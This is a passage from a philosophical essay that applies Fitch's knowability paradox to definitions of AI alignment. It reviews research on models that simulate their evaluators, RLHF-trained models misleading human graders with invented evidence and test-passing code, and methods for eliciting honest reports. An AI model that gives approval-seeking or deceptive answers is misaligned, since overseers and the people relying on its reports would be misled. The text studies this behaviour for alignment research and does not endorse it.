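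The repair works, but the new principle is no longer a definition. Wright acknowledges that it is not an analysis of truth, because it only describes what would hold if somebody examined a claim and does not give an equivalent of "this claim is true". A definition of alignment has to classify every output, but an account repaired in the same way would not classify the file that nobody opens.

### The intuitionistic reply

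An anti-realist can accept the Church-Fitch proof up to line 8 and reject line 9. Williamson pointed out in 1982 that the last step requires removing a double negation, which intuitionistic logic does not allow. What remains is

q → ¬¬Kq

The formula above means that no truth is definitely never known. The anti-realist can also say that not every truth is known, because in intuitionistic logic this does not imply that some truth is unknown. Dummett welcomed the result and came to regard the formula as the best statement of his position.

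Kvanvig asks why we should accept this indirect way of admitting ignorance when the ordinary one seems perfectly clear. The reply also still implies that if no one ever knows that q, then not-q. The corresponding rule for approval is that entry 4,812 is not wrong if no reviewer ever judges it wrong, which means a hospital could guarantee an accurate log by dismissing its reviewers.

A complete record of the reviewers' verdicts makes the problem worse, because someone can check it to find out whether any reviewer judged the entry wrong. Because this check is sure to settle the question, an intuitionist accepts that either some reviewer did or none did. If none did, then by the rule the entry is not wrong. So if the entry is wrong, some reviewer judged it wrong, which is the conclusion that the change of logic was supposed to prevent. Intuitionistic logic may work for mathematics or for claims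 about an endless future, but it does not help with approval by a fixed group of reviewers.

### Restricting the principle

Tennant restricts the knowability principle to claims that someone could know without contradiction, which he calls Cartesian. "q, and no one ever knows q" is not Cartesian, so line 3 of the proof no longer follows.

Michael Hand and Kvanvig objected in 1999 that the only reason for this restriction is to avoid the paradox. Kvanvig later called the approach a non-starter in *Restriction strategies for knowability*. Tennant answered that philosophers often refine an analysis by excluding special cases. He added that his dispute with realists concerns truths we cannot know because of their subject, not their logical form. Others have looked for an independent reason to accept the restriction. *Paradox Lost* (2004) finds one in related arguments about the existence of God,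 and Douven derives an equivalent restriction from the relations between knowledge, belief and assertion.

Williamson argued in 2000 that the restriction does not even block the paradox. His argument, adapted to the log, uses two claims about n, the number of entries.

- Entry 4,812 is wrong, and if anyone ever knows this, n is even.
- Entry 4,812 is wrong, and if anyone ever knows this, n is odd.

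If the entry is wrong and nobody ever knows it, both claims are true, because the condition after "if" is never met. Suppose each is Cartesian, so that someone could know it. Anyone who knew the claim about "even" would know that the entry is wrong, so n would be even. Likewise, if someone knew the claim about "odd", n would be odd. But n is a particular number, say 6,000, so it could not be even in one possible situation and odd in another.

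Tennant replied that one of the claims is not Cartesian. If n is 6,000, knowing the claim about "odd" would imply that 6,000 is odd, which is contradictory. This is a fair reply if false arithmetic counts as a contradiction, though Williamson did not accept it.

Dummett suggested a different restriction in 2001, under which only basic statements have to be knowable and the truth of compound statements depends on the truth of their parts. Similarly, evaluators of alignment could judge only simple claims and use logic to determine the rest. But the log sentence would then count as aligned if each half were true, even though every competent reviewer who examined the whole sentence would reject it.

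Tennant can allow exceptions because he is defending a general principle about truth, but exceptions are a bigger problem for a definition of alignment. If approval does not determine the status of the log sentence, something else must, most obviously whether the sentence is true. Anyone who defines alignment by approval but exempts such sentences has therefore adopted the realist's standard for them.

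### Knowing from another situation

Edgington proposed that people in other possible situations could know the truths that nobody knows in this one. She argued that this would be like our ordinary knowledge of situations that never arise. For example, a patient who keeps a tooth may know that it would have hurt to have it pulled. Her principle is that if p is actually true, then someone in some possible situation knows that p is actually true.

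Suppose entry 4,812 contains a mistake, and the only reviewer who might have checked it went to lunch instead. If she had stayed and found the mistake, she could have thought, "If I had gone to lunch, this entry would still have been wrong and nobody would have noticed." It seems she could have known this, and there is no contradiction, because in that situation somebody does notice.

Williamson objected that a person in another situation could not pick out ours from all the others in which she goes to lunch. If she says "actually", she means her own situation, and nothing in ours can affect her. Edgington answered in 2010 that the two situations can share a causal history until they diverge. That makes it easier to accept that the person's thought is about something close to our situation, but perhaps not that it is about exactly ours.

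Williamson also complained that the principle covers too little. If the entry is wrong in the actual situation, then in every possible situation it is true that the entry is wrong in the actual one. So the principle guarantees only that certain necessary truths are knowable, whereas anti-realists wanted to cover ordinary claims that might have been false.

The reply has a more immediate drawback for an approval definition. The AI wrote that no reviewer will ever judge the entry wrong, but the reviewer who skips lunch approves a different statement, about what would have happened. The AI's sentence is false in her situation, and she would be right to reject it.

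### Decidable but never approved

Another reply accepts that there are truths nobody could know but denies that this matters, because people can still decide whether the sentences expressing them are true. Knowles's example is "My sock drawer contains 55 socks and this is never known." Anyone can settle it by counting, although the answer will always be no. If there are not 55 socks, the sentence is false, and if there are 55, somebody now knows it, so the sentence is still false. The log sentence is decidable in the same way.

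Joseph Melia argued in 1991 that this leaves anti-realism untouched, while Williamson thought it did not help anti-realists. Knowles takes a position between them by separating two of Dummett's views. The first is that a statement is determinately true or false only if people could decide it. Fitch's sentences do not threaten this view, because they are decidable. The second explains what makes a statement true rather than false in terms of what would justify asserting it. Anti-realists cannot defend this second view by appealing to decidability, because whether people can decide a statement does not depend on whether it is true.

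An approval definition needs the second kind of account because its purpose is to separate aligned outputs from unaligned ones. A reviewer could examine any sentence in the AI's file, but if she examined the log sentence she would reject it, even if it would have remained true had she not examined it.

### Damage to the four views

The proof is most damaging to the view that approval means verification in principle. Its supporters wanted an evaluator whose approval would always match the truth, but no improvement to the evaluator can achieve this for the log sentence. More time, better instruments or a proof checker would only help her discover that the entry is wrong, which would make the sentence false. Superassertibility and the end of inquiry have the same problem if they are meant to cover every truth. The exceptions are few, and all are claims about whether anyone examines or judges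 something, so the view can still be a good guide to other claims even though it fails as a definition.

Anyone who holds the ambitious form of the unsettled view has already adopted intuitionistic logic, so the proof creates no new contradiction for them. But it does make their position look worse. Nobody can check whether the patient was in pain, so refusing to say that there is a fact about it can seem cautious. A reviewer could have checked entry 4,812 in five minutes, though, and it is a mistake about the log to deny that the entry is wrong just because no reviewer checked it.

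A supporter of defining alignment by approval could avoid the proof by not claiming that all truths deserve approval. On this literal reading, an output is aligned if the evaluator would approve it, and some true outputs are not aligned. That is consistent, but it means that an AI's truthful report of an evaluator's final mistake is not aligned.

The log sentence is no problem for the realist definition, whose condition it meets if the entry is wrong and no reviewer ever judges it so. The AI is not a reviewer, so it may even know that the sentence is true when the evaluators do not. For example, it might have checked the entry itself and learnt that the hospital will delete the log tonight. If the AI sends the sentence to a reviewer, she may check the entry and judge it wrong, which would make the sentence false. A truthful AI that wants the log corrected should therefore say only that entry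 4,812 is wrong.

Honesty is also unaffected, because it requires an AI to report what it believes, not to be able to report every truth. If the hospital counted the AI as one of its reviewers, the AI could no longer sincerely assert the log sentence, because it would have to believe both that the entry is wrong and that no reviewer, including itself, ever judges it wrong.

None of this answers Dummett's challenge to the realist. Speakers can show that they understand the log sentence by checking the pharmacy's stock and reading the reviewers' verdicts. They have no comparable way to show that they understand what would make "She felt no pain" true of the patient.

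## Whether feedback can teach an AI the difference

Whether developers define alignment as approval, truth or honesty, they usually train an AI by having an evaluator grade its answers. Training then makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. But nobody can grade an answer about a patient's last minutes if they left no trace, so how the AI answers depends on what it learnt from questions that somebody could grade.

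### Pleasing the trainer

In Christiano's 2020 example, developers can check what a model predicts Alice will say, but not what it reports about her thoughts. They hope training will make it report what it has actually inferred about her thoughts. They may instead get the instrumental policy, which gives whatever answer it predicts will most please the person training it.

The instrumental policy may be easier to learn. A model that knows a lot about people can already predict its trainer, so it only has to learn to give the answer it predicts the trainer wants, while an honest model has to learn how to translate its internal picture into English. A weak model would often misjudge what its trainers wanted, but Christiano expected this problem to disappear by the time models reached human level. At that point, the instrumental policy scores higher than honesty if the truth sometimes looks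 wrong to the trainers. If it never does, the two score the same, and the developers may have little control over which one they get.

Christiano and colleagues made the problem more concrete in 2021 by considering what the SmartVault's reporter, which answers questions about what is really happening, might learn from training on scenes simple enough for people to understand. One possible result is a "direct translator", which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. Another is a "human simulator", which uses only the planned actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

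The translator and the simulator give identical answers on the training scenes, so training doesn't favor the translator. If the people who label the scenes make even one mistake, the simulator fits the labels better, because it copies the mistake.

Better labels help less than one might expect, because training against a better evaluator can produce a reporter that simulates that evaluator. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool the camera, and then labels the scene truthfully. The camera has a hundred software flaws, and the operator exploits the ninth. An observer who thinks only of the twelfth, seventeenth and ninetieth notices nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred flaws gets it right, but would still miss tampering that no human would think of.

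### Two theorems about evaluators

Friedl and colleagues, who call such a reporter an evaluation simulator, made this argument precise with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows show how facts, an AI's decisions and its reward depend on one another. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody has measured whether the sun was shining. The AI may be able to infer this from the measurements, but the developers cannot observe it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

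Let Y be the fact in question, D the AI's answer and E the evaluator's own view of the right answer. The AI gets a reward of 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, for some question,

argmax_y P(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | o)

Here o is everything the AI observes, and argmax_y picks out the most probable value. In words, the AI's best guess about what the evaluator will say differs from its best guess about the truth. For example, suppose that, given a monitor's data, a patient is 80% likely to be in pain, but the AI knows that the nurse grading its answer is 90% likely to say the patient is not. Then the answer "in pain" has an expected reward of 0.1, and "not in pain" has an expected reward of 0.9.

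By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. "Robustly capable" means the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in every situation under consideration. The proof follows the example. The reward depends on matching the evaluator, so the best policy gives the evaluator's answer even where the agent believes something else. Unpredictable mistakes may do less harm. If the nurse sometimes presses the wrong button at random, the truth can still be the best guess about her verdict, so an honest policy can still have the highest expected reward.

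Theorem 5.2 concerns evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If training is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in the training situations, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

1. During training, the evaluator's verdict always matches the best guess about the truth. The goal "say what is most probably true" and the goal "say what the evaluator will say" therefore favour the same answers.
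2. In some other situation the evaluator is wrong, and the two goals favour different answers.
3. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere does as well as possible in training, so indifferent training may produce it.

This does not make a simulator likely. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either, so much of the conclusion is already in the premise. The theorem is useful because it shows that developers need some reason other than the feedback for training to favour the honest agent. Christiano and colleagues had looked for one in regularisation, which steers training towards some models over others that fit the data equally well, but argued that the versions they examined were not enough.

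The theorems also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. These assumptions exclude cases like the miasma example, where the AI's concepts don't match those of the people asking.

Moreover, every variable in such a diagram has a value, so anyone who adds one for whether the patient was in pain has assumed, as the realist does, that there is a fact about it. An anti-realist can reject that variable and still accept both theorems, because each theorem requires only that the evaluator make some mistakes, even if a better inquirer could expose all of them.

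### Two reporters

A hypothetical example shows what feedback can and cannot distinguish. A hospital trains an AI to say whether patients were in pain, and a nurse grades its answers. Training could produce either a translator, which gives its own best guess, or a simulator, which gives the answer the nurse would give. All 1,000 training questions are about patients she sat with, and she judges each patient's pain correctly.

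The hospital then asks the AI about 1,000 patients who were alone. For 985 of them, the chart is clear and both reporters are right. For another 10, the chart suggests peaceful sleep, but a recording of brain activity that the AI can interpret and the nurse cannot shows pain. The last 5 left no evidence. Slightly more than half of similar patients are in pain, so the translator's best guess is "in pain". When unsure, the nurse gives families the more comforting answer, so the simulator says "not in pain".

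| Questions | Number | Translator | Simulator | Who could expose a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | right | right | the nurse |
| In use, clear chart | 985 | right | right | the nurse |
| In use, misleading chart | 10 | "in pain" | "not in pain" | a neurologist |
| In use, no evidence | 5 | "in pain" | "not in pain" | no one |

Both reporters get full marks in training. In use, the nurse would approve all 1,000 of the simulator's answers but only 985 of the translator's. A neurologist who studied the recordings would find the translator right on all 995 questions that anyone can settle, and the simulator right on 985 of them. Nobody can say which reporter was right about the last five patients, and if the anti-realist is correct, nobody can even assume that one of them was.

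Which reporter is better aligned depends on the definition of alignment. The simulator does better by the nurse's approval, while the translator does better by honesty. By the standard of truth, the translator is ahead on the ten, and the result on the five is unknown. But developers who held any of these definitions could have used the same 1,000 questions and grades. The choice of definition affects what training produces only if it changes the questions, the grades or the way training uses them.

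Feedback can teach the AI the difference on the ten misleading charts. If the hospital adds similar cases to the training set and has the neurologist grade them, the simulator of the nurse would score lower. A simulator of the neurologist would not, and if the neurologist also gives families the benefit of the doubt, that simulator would still differ from the translator on the five.

For the five, the hospital could stop asking for a best guess and reward the answer "There is no evidence either way." In simple cases, both reporters would then learn to say this when the nurse sees no evidence. However, the nurse cannot always tell a patient who left no evidence from one whose evidence only the AI can read. Suppose a patient's chart is blank but her recording shows agony. The translator would report the pain, while the simulator would say there was no evidence, because the nurse sees none.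 A rule that works for facts hidden from everyone can therefore teach an AI to withhold facts hidden only from its evaluator.

### What an AI's internals can show

Dummett asked how speakers could show, in their use of a sentence, that they grasped a truth condition nobody could recognise. One can ask something similar of developers who say that their AI has learnt to report the truth and not just what its evaluator would approve. Nothing in the 1,000 training answers shows this. Feedback is also in the same position as an adult teaching a child the word "pain", who can correct the child only in cases where somebody can tell. (This comparison is a reconstruction, which neither Dummett nor Friedl and colleagues made.)

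The parallel is incomplete. If asked whether a patient who left no evidence was in pain, Dummett's realist and anti-realist would both admit that they do not know, whereas the two reporters would give opposite answers. The reporters' difference therefore does show in their use of language, although nobody can tell which answer is correct.

Theorem 5.2 covers only training that depends on an AI's behaviour, but people can also look inside an AI. They might find that one reporter's answers depend on its picture of the patient and the other's on its picture of the nurse. This would be good evidence about which reporter is honest, even for the five patients. It would not show whether those patients were in pain, because the translator has only an estimate based on other patients. Inspection therefore helps someone who defines alignment by honesty, but it does not answer Dummett's challenge to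 the realist.

Training partly determines how much an inspection can find. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares two ways of training an assistant based on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Honesty training made the assistant easier to monitor from what it wrote, raising the score for a monitor that asked follow-up questions from 0.754 to 0.849. The score for tools that read the assistant's activations barely changed, from 0.638 to 0.639, but it rose to 0.829 with the other method, observer training. Training an AI to answer honestly may therefore leave its beliefs as hard to read from its activations as before.

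Using such a tool to give feedback would bring back part of the original problem, because the tool would become one of the AI's evaluators. An AI that could predict the tool's mistakes might learn to give answers that the tool rates highly instead of reporting its beliefs.

### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

Researchers have tested whether training on approval makes models more convincing than correct. The best-known evidence from 2024 is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to maximise a reward that usually comes from a second model trained to predict human judgements.

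In one task, the AI chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for the checks people usually make. After the AI was trained, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The experimenters had an answer key for both tasks.

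Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also became worse at spotting errors. In one version of the story task, they accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before its training and 65.1% afterwards. For programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented supporting evidence and wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests.

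Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported that the original code cut each story to a small fraction of its length. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text had too little information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model that could read them in full, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

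The critics repeated only one version of the story task and did not repeat the human study. They also changed several things at once. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The critics agree that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. In a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original researchers defended the design by saying that shortened inputs are common in practice and that real evaluators seldom have time to read long documents.

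The 2024 result is therefore poor evidence about models that could have found the right answer, but it is more informative about what happens when neither the model nor its grader can find it. In the rerun of the original set-up, the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. A grader who has not seen the story can reward an argument only for being persuasive, just as a family with no evidence about a death can respond only to how an account sounds. Even here, though, the answer was hidden only from the participants, and anyone else could have found it by opening the full story.

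### Questions evaluators cannot check

More recent experiments test whether truthful answering carries over from questions that people can grade to questions they cannot. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result, using a method that needs no human grades. The method searches for labels that are logically consistent with each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. In one test, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time. The method reached 80% accuracy, the same as using the correct labels and better than using the human labels.

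The method depends on the model already treating the right concept as important. The researchers also tried to elicit an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, and the method did no better than guessing.

Truth may not be the most prominent concept either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of this kind, along with methods that train on easy questions in the hope that the training carries over to hard ones. They used maths problems with one right and one wrong solution. When a character in the prompt agreed with a solution picked at random, accuracy fell because some methods followed the character's opinion. On political statements, most methods detected which side a statement favoured, even when the prompt asked whether it was accurate. No method was reliable across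 the tests, and combining methods helped only somewhat.

One of their tests mixed maths problems with "impossible tasks", which were political value judgements that a good method would give middling scores. Despite the name, these tasks differ from the patient's case, where the evidence has disappeared. They are difficult because people disagree about values or because they may have no objective answer.

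Another approach is to tell the model how good its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to say whether a user's answer to a simple sum was correct, using a reward that favoured agreeing with the user. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed. After training, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed, a description that had not appeared in training. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. But in three of the nine training runs, the model still tended to agree with the user. The experiment also used one-digit sums, which any evaluator can check, so the weak evaluator existed only in the reward formula.

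Other work finds similar limits. *Trust Functions* (2026) surveys experiments in which strong models learn from weaker ones, and reports that the students can surpass their teachers but still do worse than models trained on correct labels. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an "honest persona" trained to report a model's misbehaviour. It worked well on kinds of misbehaviour it had not seen in training, except that it was very bad at detecting invented statistics unless its training had included them. The proposed explanation is that a model needs different internal information to tell whether it made something up than to tell whether it behaved badly. An AI that invents peaceful deaths would pose the same difficulty.

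In one experiment, the choice between truth and honesty as the standard changed the grades, and so changed what training produced. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training a model to give some false answers and then admit its errors when asked, in the hope that it will become more honest about other things. The researchers tried two kinds of label on hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. When the labels trained it to admit an error whenever its answer was wrong, the honesty largely failed to carry over. When they trained it to admit an error only where it believed its answer was wrong, much of the honesty returned. A plausible reason is that the first kind of label teaches a model to confess to errors it does not know it has made, rather than to report its beliefs.

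Training for honesty also depends on being able to measure it. Developers might train an AI to do well on existing honesty tests, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that this works only as well as the tests do.

All these experiments concern facts hidden only from the evaluator, because the researchers needed an answer key to score the results. The bloggers had stated their own gender, and the maths problems had known solutions. Researchers could imitate the patient's case by withholding the key from everyone who takes part, but the researchers themselves could still look up the answers. If they destroyed the key, they could no longer tell which answers were true. Without a key, they can still test whether an AI claims to know more than its evidence supports, for example by removing all the relevant evidence from a patient's file and checking whether the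 AI still says that she felt no pain.
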